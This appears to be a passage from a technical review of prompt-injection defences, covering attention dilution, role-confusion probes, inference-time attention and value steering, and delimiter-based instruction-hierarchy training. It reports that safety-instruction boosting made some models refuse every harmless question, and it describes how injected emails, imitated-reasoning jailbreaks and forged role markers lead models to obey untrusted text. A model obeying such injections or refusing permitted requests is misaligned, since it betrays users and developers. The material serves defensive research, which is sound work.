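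This comes closer than complete blocking to testing how much attention matters, because the model can still read the whole suffix. But the test used suffixes from the standard method, which isn't designed to evade the mitigation. Ordinary injections may also work differently. Handwritten jailbreaks had much lower dominance than the optimised suffixes, so limiting the most salient tokens might be less effective against them.

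### Whether losing attention causes the failure

Heads that distinguish attacked from clean prompts may respond to any text that looks like an instruction, whether or not the model obeys it. Attention Tracker, AttnDA and Rennervate learn from labels that record only whether an injection is present. *BASIS* (2026) describes attention-head probes that use separate labels for an injection's presence and its success, which makes it possible to look for heads that track obedience. Even those heads might only reflect a decision made elsewhere.

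Blocking attention to an injected text also leaves it partly open whether the injection works by taking attention from the developer's instruction or by being mistaken for a command. In either case, the model can't obey text it can't attend to.

Partially blocking attention to injected text can at least show where the text has its effect. *IterInject* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3.5-27B with injections from AgentDojo. Attention to the injected text was concentrated in layers 31–47, where a few heads attended to it substantially more in successful attacks than in failed ones. Blocking that attention in these layers reversed 32% of 28 successful attacks, compared with 14% for early layers and 11% for late ones.

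The paper concludes that the competition for attention in layers 31–47 decides whether an attack succeeds. But the percentages correspond to nine, four and three attacks, so the differences could be partly chance. About two-thirds of the attacks also still succeeded despite the blocking. By layer 31, earlier heads may already have copied the injected instruction to other positions, where the blocking doesn't affect it.

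If attention decided which instruction a model follows, a warning that received more attention should protect the model better. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compares three warnings in a system that uses Qwen3-4B to grade students' answers, where a student may insert an instruction to award a high score.

| Warning | Position | Attention on the warning | Drop in attention on the injection |
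|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 55% |
| Check the answer for attacks | After the answer | 0.071 | 28% |
| Follow the grading rules | After the answer | 0.090 | 32% |

The warning that received the most attention was not the one that most reduced attention to the injection. Position is a likely reason, because the causal mask lets a warning change the vectors of the injected text only if the warning comes before the answer. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the early warning shapes how the model first interprets the answer. But the three warnings also differ in wording, and this was a small case study that averaged attention over all layers and heads. It measured protection by attention to the injection, not by the grade, so it doesn't show which warning best prevented inflated scores.

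A model can also attend to the right word and still produce the wrong one. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked models for a haiku on one topic while altering their internal vectors to represent another, without changing the prompt's text. In the four models whose answers Ou could score, 95 of 96 haikus were about the substituted topic.

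Ou then measured attention to the true topic in a version of the prompt where the alteration left that word intact. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the positions just before the reply gave the word two to three times their usual attention, but this didn't affect the answer. When Ou blocked all attention to the word, every haiku was still about the substituted topic. Without the alteration, the same blocking made the model lose the topic every time, while blocking an equal amount of attention to random tokens had no effect.

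Certain heads complete a sentence by attending to an earlier name and copying it. After Ou altered the vectors to represent a different name, these heads attended to the original name at 100–120% of the usual strength, but their output favoured the substitute. Ou's explanation is that the alteration had replaced the information in the value vectors at the positions the heads read from.

Someone who controls only an email can't alter a model's vectors directly, and Ou found that text had a weaker effect. When Ou replaced the alteration with a written request for the wrong topic, and a later sentence named the right one, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about the right topic in six of eight cases. With the alteration, a sentence naming the right topic led to a haiku solely about that topic just 3% of the time across the four models. So although the study doesn't show that ordinary prompt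 injections work this way, it shows that attention to the correct instruction isn't always enough. When it isn't, a defence would also have to change the value vectors or the information behind them.

The missing experiment for ordinary injections is to restore the developer's instruction to its usual share of attention while leaving the injected text readable. If the model then returned to its task, the lost attention would be at least part of the reason it had followed the injection. If it still followed the email, it had more likely misclassified the email's sentence as a legitimate instruction.

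## How models represent who is speaking

Suppose the supplier's email reaches the model inside tags that mark it as tool output, but one sentence in it reads like a request from the user. Ye and colleagues describe *role confusion*, in which the model represents such a sentence as user text despite its tags and then gives it a user's authority.

A model may ignore an injected command because it correctly represents the command as outside material, or only because it recognises a type of attack from its training. Recognising known attacks gives little protection against new types. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors.

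### How role probes work

In ordinary conversations, text in user tags also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on them could learn the writing style and ignore the tags. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of general pretraining text and put a copy of each passage in the tags for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool).

At each layer, they then trained a *role probe*, a linear classifier that estimates which tags surround a token:

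P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Here h is the model's internal vector at the token, and the probe learns a direction w and a constant b for each role. The probability for the user role is the token's *Userness*. The probabilities for the other roles are its Systemness, Toolness, Assistantness and CoTness. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

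The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can't use topic or style to distinguish them. Ye and colleagues left out the vectors of the tag tokens. They also added filler text to keep the passages at comparable positions, since some templates put the final answer after a block of reasoning. The remaining differences come from the tags' effect on the vectors of the text inside them.

To be accepted, a probe also had to identify roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training. Style and tags agree in those conversations, so a probe that responds to both would also pass.

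### Style against tags

In their main test, Ye and colleagues took a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes and ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for the role it sounds like.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (CoTness) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
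| Replies (Assistantness) | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User messages (Userness) | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, although the probe had learned only from the effects of tags. Even inside user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%.

To see whether this holds beyond one conversation, the researchers moved the text of 200 conversations from its correct tags into tool tags, which resembles an indirect injection. The table shows the scores of the user messages in four open models.

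| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style affected these scores much more than the tags did, and it outweighed them from the early layers onward. The tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. If they alone determined the scores, Userness in the third column would be close to zero.

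For the system role, position matters more than the tags. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the inserted prompt's Systemness was only 5%, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. Systemness also fell quickly with distance when the system prompt came first. The later part of a long system prompt may therefore stop being represented as system text, as well as receive a smaller share of attention.

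*The Illusion of Role Separation* found that models fine-tuned to distinguish system from user text often use similar shortcuts, relying on the type of task and on closeness to the start of the text.

Models can still disregard a system prompt at the start when it conflicts with another instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared an operator's instruction in the real system message with the same text labelled as the operator's in a user message. When the operator's instruction came first and conflicted with another, models followed it less often in the real system message than in the labelled user message, in 24 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The position result implies that a system message at the start should have high Systemness, so a high score probably doesn't guarantee that the model will obey the message.

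### From role scores to obedience

To link role scores to behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained an injected command. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied across 212 templates, which attributed the command to the user, to another role or to nobody. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

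Templates that attributed the command to the user tended to produce both high Userness and successful attacks. With the declared role held constant, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness still went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

In a separate test, Ye and colleagues combined harmful requests with text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average. When another model rewrote the imitations in ordinary language while keeping their argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

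Changing individual features of the style shows a similar pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, rewriting only the sentence structure lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and success from 61% to 26%. Rewriting only the pronouns lowered CoTness by just 4 points and success by 3.

The quality of the argument mattered much less. Imitations that gave absurd reasons for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave plausible reasons. This fits the idea that the models treated the text as a conclusion they had already reached, because they should have rejected absurd reasons from someone else.

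Role scores also help predict the outcome of ordinary conflicts between system and user instructions. In 160 prompts with contradictory instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which side gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can predict obedience without measuring what causes it. Mogford, a professional red-teamer who reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, compares such a probe to a thermometer, which can show who has a fever, though lowering its reading won't cure them.

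Mogford tested it by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state without changing the text. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness as intended but had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. When both had a CoTness of about 0.93, the imitations succeeded 75% of the time and the rewritten versions 25%.

That result isn't clear evidence against role confusion, because the method may have been too weak to influence the decision. In Mogford's control, a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had almost no effect. Replacing the imitation's vectors with those of the rewritten text cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did random changes of the same size. With only 16 requests, neither intervention settled the question.

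Two of Mogford's other findings count somewhat against the probe. About 95% of the difference between the vectors of the imitated and rewritten text lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. Among texts of the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which attacks would succeed.

Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the role representation and not the vector that controls it. Ye also conceded that rewriting the style changes many things at once, which makes that experiment hard to interpret.

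Ye's case for causation rests mainly on the web-page trials, in which the command stayed the same and only the surrounding text changed. Ye argues that any hidden cause of both Userness and success would have to vary with the real tags when the words are the same, respond to a false claim about the source, and affect obedience. In Ye's view, anything that meets all three conditions is either the role representation or a component of it.

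Salience could also explain the results. A model may attend more to text in user tags than to the same text in tool tags, and falsely claiming that the text comes from the user may have the same effect. This extra attention could make the model more likely to obey a command in the text. The trials didn't measure attention, so they can't rule this out.

A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b was more successful than Mogford's. The steering vector was the average difference between a command's vectors when the page attributed it to the user and when the page attributed it to a tool. Adding this vector at layer 11 raised the success rate of tool-attributed commands from almost zero to nearly 80%, much more than random vectors did. Subtracting it from user-attributed commands brought their success rate close to zero.

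This is the most direct evidence that the command's own representation affects obedience. It doesn't isolate the effect of role, though, because the vector contains everything that differs between the two attributions, including anything that makes the command more salient. It also doesn't cover imitated reasoning, which depends more on style than on a stated source.

### One feature or two

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate a single feature, by which they mean that both move a token's vector along the direction the probe measures. The two movements can otherwise be quite different.

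Suppose vectors have only two components and the probe measures Userness from the first. User tags move a token's vector by (1, 2), and a user's writing style moves it by (3, −4). Both raise Userness, but style raises it more. The tags raise the second component and style lowers it, so another part of the model could still use that component to distinguish them.

The training data doesn't rule this out. Because every passage appears in all five tags, the probe has to learn from the effects of the tags, but little in the training teaches it to ignore conversational style. Web text varies in style, but it probably contains little that resembles a model's reasoning. A probe trained on text whose style often doesn't match its tag would have to use a direction that depends only on the tags, if there is one.

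*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a related test in which probes distinguished instructions from data while the text's format, plain or quoted, varied independently. In the hardest version, the link between role and format was reversed between training and evaluation. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.51 for a baseline that used only format cues. The result shows that models can retain information about a text's role that doesn't depend on its format, although quotation marks are a much simpler cue than writing style.

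Several directions can also separate the same two groups, so an accurate probe doesn't identify the one direction that a model uses. The probe that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used to predict the winner of a conflict was one of three they built by different methods. The other two reached 81% and 92% accuracy, yet the three directions were far from parallel, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

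Models may track roles in more than one way. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes tracking by content, which uses a message's style and meaning, from tracking by structure, which uses the tokens around the message. Structural tracking can also fail, for example if a model relies on the nearest text that resembles a role marker instead of the real special tokens. False content combined with false structure generally fooled the models in that work.

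Authority can also come from social status rather than a role. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng found that the probe directions for system–user conflicts were nearly at right angles to those for social conflicts, such as one between a chief executive and an intern. An email that claims to come from an important person might therefore gain influence without a role probe classifying it as user or system text.

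Current evidence suggests that tags and style have overlapping, but probably not identical, effects on a token's vector. If so, training could teach the model to rely more on the part that comes from the tags. If the effects were identical, no later layer could separate them, and a defence would have to change how the model forms its representations.

### Models that outsiders cannot probe

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They note that the method only works when roles are linearly separable. The user and assistant roles were separable in every model they tested, but the reasoning role was separable less often. The clearest results may come from a model that particularly suits the method, because gpt-oss-20b separated its roles unusually well.

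Outsiders can test only the behaviour of closed models. Attacks using imitated reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's o4-mini and 17–52% of the time against three GPT-5 models. Changing the style of the imitated reasoning made the attacks much less effective in every case. These results are consistent with role confusion, but attacks can also succeed for other reasons.

Ye and colleagues report that newer closed models mostly resist this attack, apparently because they have learned to detect that the text doesn't resemble their own reasoning. If so, these models still identify the source of text by its style. Ye, writing as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their own reasoning, which would also make that reasoning a less faithful guide to their behavior.

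### How role and attention work together

Role confusion concerns which role the model assigns to a token, and the attention account concerns how much attention the token receives from later positions. Both affect the token's contribution to a head's output, αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is its value vector. The token's key, which helps determine αⱼ, is computed from the same residual stream vector as vⱼ. If that vector represents a sentence in an email as user text, both αⱼ and vⱼ can therefore change.

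Suppose a head's queries favour keys that look like user text, and the false role raises the sentence's logit by 2. The sentence's weight relative to every other token then becomes 7.4 times as large. The value vector may also change, so that later layers receive "the user wants this" instead of "the email contains this". Reducing the attention weight would weaken this error without correcting it.

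Heavy attention to the supplier's sentence is harmless if the model represents it correctly. A good summary may have to report the supplier's request.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured both signals on the same attacks. They gave Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B 2,000 injected prompts each and recorded which ones the model obeyed. They then compared the successful and the failed attacks separately with 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC for Attention Tracker, for the Systemness of the untrusted text, and for PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections in prompts.

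| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Systemness | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention and Systemness detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as the two accounts predict. PIShield did the opposite, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy both to recognise and to refuse.

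Successful attacks may also have differed in wording. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successes came from attacks that Gupta and Tembey had strengthened with text presenting the injected instruction as authoritative, which could have raised both scores. But only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes came from strengthened attacks, and the pattern was at least as strong for Qwen. The comparison doesn't show whether either signal predicts success when the other stays the same, so a false role might work mainly by drawing attention.

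A defence can target either the model's attention to a token or its representation of the token's source. *Heads of Security* (2026) limits each head's attention according to a token's actual source, which could help even if the model misrepresents that source. Role embeddings aim to correct the representation.

A model that recognises an injection doesn't always resist it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection, whether or not it then complied. Gupta and Tembey report that the work examined 634 turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Those failures are hard to explain as mistakes about who was speaking.

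## Raising attention to instructions while the model runs

A developer usually knows which tokens hold the authorised instruction, even when the model misidentifies who is speaking. In *attention steering*, a program uses this knowledge to mark the instruction and increase the model's attention to it during inference, without retraining.

### Scaling weights and shifting logits

Some steering methods multiply attention weights and others add to logits, but the two operations are equivalent. Multiplying a token's exponential in the softmax by m gives

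m × exp(s) = exp(s + log m)

so a factor of 10 is the same as adding 2.3 to the logit. A program can also multiply the finished weights and then rescale them to sum to one. The result is the same again, because all the weights in a head have the same denominator.

If an instruction has a share p of a head's attention and steering multiplies its tokens by m, then

new share / (1 − new share) = m × p / (1 − p)

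Three well-known methods differ in how they set m and in which heads they apply it.

- **PASTA.** Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. In selected heads, it multiplies the weight of every token outside the marked text by 0.01 and rescales. This is the same as setting m to 100 for the marked text, or adding 4.6 to its logits.
- **SpotLight.** This method, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, works in every head, but only when p is below a chosen target. It then sets m to target / p.
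- **InstABoost.** Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a fixed bias B to the instruction's logits in every head and layer, so m is always e^B.

Split-softmax and Xiang's length-dependent boost, both described earlier, belong to the same family.

Suppose the supplier's email contains an injected sentence, and a head gives 5% of its attention to the developer's instruction, 35% to the injected sentence and 60% to the rest of the email. The table shows how PASTA, SpotLight with a target of 30%, and InstABoost with a factor of 10 change these shares.

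| | Before | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor m | – | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Developer's instruction | 5% | 84% | 24% | 34% |
| Injected sentence | 35% | 6% | 28% | 24% |
| Rest of the email | 60% | 10% | 48% | 41% |

In a head that already gives the instruction 40% of its attention, PASTA would raise that share to 99% and InstABoost would raise it to 87%, while SpotLight would leave it unchanged.

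SpotLight misses its 30% target because the boost also enlarges the softmax total. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share of attention lies between target / (1 + target) and the target itself, so a 30% target guarantees a share of only 23%.

None of the three methods changes the ratio of attention between the injected sentence and the rest of the email. A boost that reduces attention to the injection also reduces attention to the invoice details the summary needs, by the same proportion.

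### How many heads to steer, and how strongly

To choose which heads PASTA would steer, Zhang and colleagues steered each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads for each task, and kept those near the top of every ranking. LLaMA-7B did best with 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads steered. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) puts the time for this search at about two hours, and for its own selection method at one or two minutes.

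Across four tasks, LLaMA-7B's average score was 67% without steering and 73% with three worked examples in the prompt. PASTA raised it to 86% when the attention heads to steer were chosen using other tasks, and to 95% when the tested task was also used to choose them.

One of these tasks asked for a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. With attention heads chosen on other tasks, the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 60% to 88%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 55% to 49%.

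Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering every head worked best, and that steering a single layer, or one head in one layer, often did worse than no steering. This fits the evidence that instruction following is spread across many components. But Zhang and colleagues found that PASTA worked worse when applied to all heads than to selected ones. Steering strength may explain the difference. PASTA's factor of 100 in every head would leave little attention for anything else, whereas SpotLight's factor falls to 1 as attention to the instruction approaches its target.

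With a target of 10%, SpotLight improved all seven models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as word limits, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 51% of prompts, up from 42%, and Qwen2.5 72B did so in 55%, up from 49%. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight cut the average drop in accuracy between the first and last turns from 18% to 9%.

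Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested the drawbacks of such gains by giving Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems with an instruction about the answer's format.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79% | 83% |
| PASTA, factor of 100 | 99% | 48% |
| PASTA, factor of 10 | 99% | 63% |
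| SpotLight, target of 30% | 99% | 38% |
| SpotLight, target of 10% | 95% | 79% |
| DIRECTER | 99% | 87% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 99% | 87% |

The stronger settings produced nearly perfect formatting but many more wrong answers, evidently because the model had lost access to much of the problem.

Kang and Kim's own remedy is DIRECTER, which compares the model's most likely next token with and without steering. It accepts the steered model's token if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise, it steers fewer layers and tries again. This removed the loss shown in the table, although ordinary worked examples did equally well.

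The check could become a weakness under attack. If an injection has made the unsteered model assign 90% probability to one token, no other token can have half that probability, so DIRECTER would reject any steering that changed the model's choice. This would happen just when steering toward the developer's instruction was most needed. Kang and Kim tested instruction following but not injections.

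### What InstABoost gains and loses

Guardieiro and colleagues evaluated InstABoost on 15 tasks, mainly in Llama-3-8B. In six tasks, the model was instructed to express an emotion, in four to act as if it sought power or wealth, and in two to comply with harmful requests. The other three covered toxic text, truthfulness and general knowledge. The baselines included the instruction alone, PASTA, SpotLight and five methods of *latent steering*, which alter the model's internal vectors directly. The table shows average success rates.

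| Task type | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or wealth seeking | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |
| Truthfulness and knowledge | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Less toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

InstABoost helped with emotions and personas but made no clear difference to factual questions or toxicity. The largest gain was on harmful requests, where the boosted instruction was to comply and a reply counted as a success if a safety classifier labeled it harmful. Steering along a random direction succeeded even more often, about 83% of the time. Some of InstABoost's gain may therefore reflect how easily this model stops refusing, rather than better instruction following.

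A judge model rated fluency from 0 to 2, with 1 allowing noticeable errors. For each method with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the most successful setting that kept average fluency at 1 or above. Fluency and relevance declined gradually as InstABoost's factor rose from 3 to 19. In one example, where the model had to sound sad while defining art, fluency fell from 2 at a factor of 3 to 1 at a factor of 19, but both replies answered the question. With a SpotLight target of 40%, the model described its sadness and did not discuss art. Latent steering damaged fluency more, and one reply it produced to the same question ended in repeated phrases.

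A fixed boost also does less against an injection in a long text. In a simplified model of rule following, Guardieiro and colleagues prove how much stronger a competing rule must be to override a boosted instruction. The required strength grows by a factor of about

(n × m + k) / (n + k)

where n is the number of instruction rules that apply and k the number of competing rules. With n = 50 and m = 10, the result is 5.5 if k is 50, but only 1.04 if k is 10,000. The boost still makes each instruction rule ten times as heavy relative to each competing rule. But it draws the extra attention from all the competing rules at once, so with 10,000 of them, a hostile one loses only about 4% of its weight.

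### Changing the value vectors instead

A token's influence also depends on its value vector. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, separate the two with *direct logit attribution*, which estimates how much each prompt token directly raises the score of a possible next word. For one head,

contribution of token j to word y = αⱼ × (vⱼ · r)

Here r is the direction in the head's output that raises the score of y. The dot product vⱼ · r is the token's *value alignment* with that word.

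Suppose the system prompt requires English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to begin its reply in French. If the user's instruction has an attention weight of 0.3 and an alignment of 4 with the first French word, it contributes 1.2 to that word's score. A system instruction with a weight of 0.2 and an alignment of −1 contributes −0.2. If the system instruction's alignment were zero, extra attention to it would lower the word's score only by taking attention from the user's instruction.

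Raising one attention weight lowers all the others, including those of harmless facts. Editing these weights is also slow, because the methods need the complete table of weights, which fast attention software never stores. In Llama-3.1-8B, generating each token took 2.4 times as long with attention steering.

Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, leaves the attention weights alone and edits the value vectors that the model has stored for the prompt:

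1. The model processes the prompt once and predicts the first word of its reply.
2. For each head, V-Steer adds up the direct contributions of the system instruction and the user instruction to that word's score.
3. In heads where the user instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25.
4. The model generates the reply from the edited vectors, at almost its normal speed.

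Within a head, scaling a value vector has the same effect on the output as scaling its attention weight and leaving the other weights unchanged. In the earlier example, V-Steer would raise the effective weight of the developer's instruction from 5% to 18% and lower that of the injected sentence from 35% to 9%. The rest of the email would keep its 60% if the program could mark the injected sentence exactly.

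Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, a benchmark of incompatible system and user constraints. Without steering, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in 4–18% of conflicts. With V-Steer, they followed it in 70–92%. Adding a sentence that stressed the system's constraint produced at most 32% compliance, and steering attention weights instead of value vectors produced 58–79%.

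The choice of heads to steer mattered. In one setting with Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was 7% without steering, 84% with V-Steer, and 5% with steering applied only to the heads that V-Steer had not selected. Steering every head worked as well as steering the selected ones, but replies collapsed into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.3% of cases.

One variant comes close to the missing experiment on whether losing attention causes disobedience. It boosted the whole system message in the same way but left the user's message unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message rose from 7% to 43%, even though the model could still read the rival instruction in full. This is good evidence that the model had disobeyed the system message partly because the message's influence was weak. However, the test involved conflicts between system and user messages, and an injection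 in a document may work differently.

The IHEval benchmark also includes conversation history and tool output. On it, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 11% to 38%, and to 48% with a written reminder of which instructions take priority. With that reminder, V-Steer matched or beat a retraining method on three of the four models compared.

But when the rival instruction was in tool output, the score stayed at zero with V-Steer alone and reached 11% with the reminder. Llama had also scored zero when the instruction in the tool output agreed with its task, so priority isn't the only cause of the failure. Still, the test provides little support for using V-Steer against indirect injection.

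### Steering as a defence

All these methods require someone to mark the right text. For V-Steer's main results on Control Illusion, the researchers knew the exact words of both constraints. In a real application, the developer can mark the application's own instruction but doesn't know which sentence in an email is an injection, or whether there is one, so the application would have to suppress the entire email.

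Zeng and colleagues tested this coarser approach by marking whole messages. It worked nearly as well as exact marking on most of Control Illusion. But on the IHEval tasks that involve extracting, generating or classifying text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15% with whole-message marking, compared with 46% with exact marking and 38% with no steering. Whole-message marking also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU from 66% to 58%. In one setting, the model followed the system message in 34% of conflicts when attention patterns were used to look for the conflicting text, compared with 83% when whole messages were marked.

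If the instruction comes after the email, its vectors may already contain information from the injected sentence, and boosting attention to the instruction would also strengthen some of that information.

Boosting attention to a safety instruction too strongly can also make the instruction useless, because the model starts refusing harmless requests. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a system prompt that listed harmful topics to refuse, then tested them on harmful requests mixed with harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Raising SpotLight's target made models refuse more of both the harmful requests and the harmless questions. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question.

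There is little evidence on deliberate attacks. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising adversarial text to future work. In *CounterSteer*, a study of a defence that edits internal vectors, Russinovich (2026) notes that V-Steer has not been tested against an adaptive attack on an agent, and regards such a test as the standard for this kind of method.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences that add text to the prompt. A benchmark's standard injections had success rates as low as 1% against some of them. Human participants then produced 265 successful attacks against one of the defences and 178 against another.

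The formulas suggest that steering has similar weaknesses. InstABoost with a factor of 10 adds 2.3 to the instruction's logits, so raising the injected text's logits by 2.3 restores the old ratio of attention between the two. SpotLight would respond by increasing its factor, but a target of 10% still leaves about 90% of the attention for everything else. The learned gates in *Heads of Security* use the same logit arithmetic and have been tested against adaptive attacks.

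Steering raises compliance with whatever it boosts. InstABoost strengthened an instruction to answer harmful requests, which the model's safety training was meant to resist. Zeng and colleagues found that V-Steer, like the steering vector in *Who is In Charge?*, works regardless of an instruction's authority. They put two conflicting constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern. When they boosted the lower-status constraint and suppressed the other, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the higher-status constraint fell from 42–60% to 13–22%.

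The program that marks the text therefore sets the order of authority, and an email can't change its mark by imitating a user's style. But a single attention boost can distinguish only two levels of authority. If it favours the system prompt over everything else, it weakens the user's legitimate request along with the email.

V-Steer changes the length of a value vector but not its direction, so it can only weaken a mistake about who is speaking, as a lower attention weight would.

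## Marking each token's role by training and by embedding

Training can correct a model's mistake about who is speaking, whereas steering can only weaken it. For training to do this, the input must reliably show where each token came from.

### Training models to rank their sources

The simplest sign of a token's role is a *delimiter*, a reserved token that marks where the instruction or the content starts or ends. The application inserts it and can strip any copies from incoming email.

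A new delimiter initially has no meaning to a model. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks, using either plain-text headings or special delimiters to separate instruction from content. Four kinds of injection then succeeded 47% of the time on average with the headings and 51% with the delimiters. Familiar role markers aren't enough either, since compliance with system prompts was low on Control Illusion.

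The model also needs examples in which ignoring the boundary produces the wrong answer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, describe a recipe that most of these defences share. The developer ranks the sources, builds prompts that contain conflicting instructions, marks each token's rank, and trains the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction. Three well-known versions use delimiters as the mark:

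- **Instruction-hierarchy training.** Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2024. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above outside content.
- **StruQ.** Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) put the instruction and the content in separate sections. Some training examples have an injected instruction in the content section, and the target reply answers only the real one.
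- **SecAlign.** This successor to StruQ keeps the delimiters but gives the model two replies to compare. The preferred reply follows the real instruction and the rejected one obeys the injection.

OpenAI's training data isn't public, so outside researchers have had to build their own. The approach is still in use. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for frontier models and criticises an earlier dataset for using fixed attacks and tending to make models refuse too much.

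StruQ's ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the correct reply. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss depends on both replies:

loss = −log σ(β × (r₊ − r₋))

r₊ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the preferred reply's probability, and r₋ is the same for the rejected reply. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β scales the difference between r₊ and r₋. In the email example, training lowers the loss by making the two-sentence summary more likely, by making the reply that obeys the supplier less likely, or both.

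DPO seems to protect models against optimised attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Kariyappa and Suh trained each of three models both ways with the same delimiters, then attacked them with text optimised using the models' internals. The attack succeeded 38–88% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 13–32% of the time after DPO, even though it ran for four times as many steps against the DPO models.

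Delimiters can work even without changes to the model's weights. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained only the embeddings of four delimiters and froze the rest of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, injections from one benchmark succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 34% with all four learned tokens at the start of the prompt, and 3% with the tokens at the content boundaries. So the tokens helped even as a general warning, but placing them around the content stopped most of the injections that still got through.

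Zhao and colleagues also put forged delimiters inside injected text, and these attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. But the training had included the same forgeries, and the researchers didn't test attacks with optimised text.

### Why a delimiter weakens inside a long document

A delimiter marks only the boundary, so a token deep inside a long email receives information about the delimiter only through attention. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal is likely to fade in long contexts.

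Under the dilution formula, a delimiter with a logit advantage of 3 over ordinary tokens gets 17% of a head's attention when it competes with 100 of them, 2% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 10,000. To get half of the attention when competing with 10,000 tokens, it would need an advantage of 9.2.

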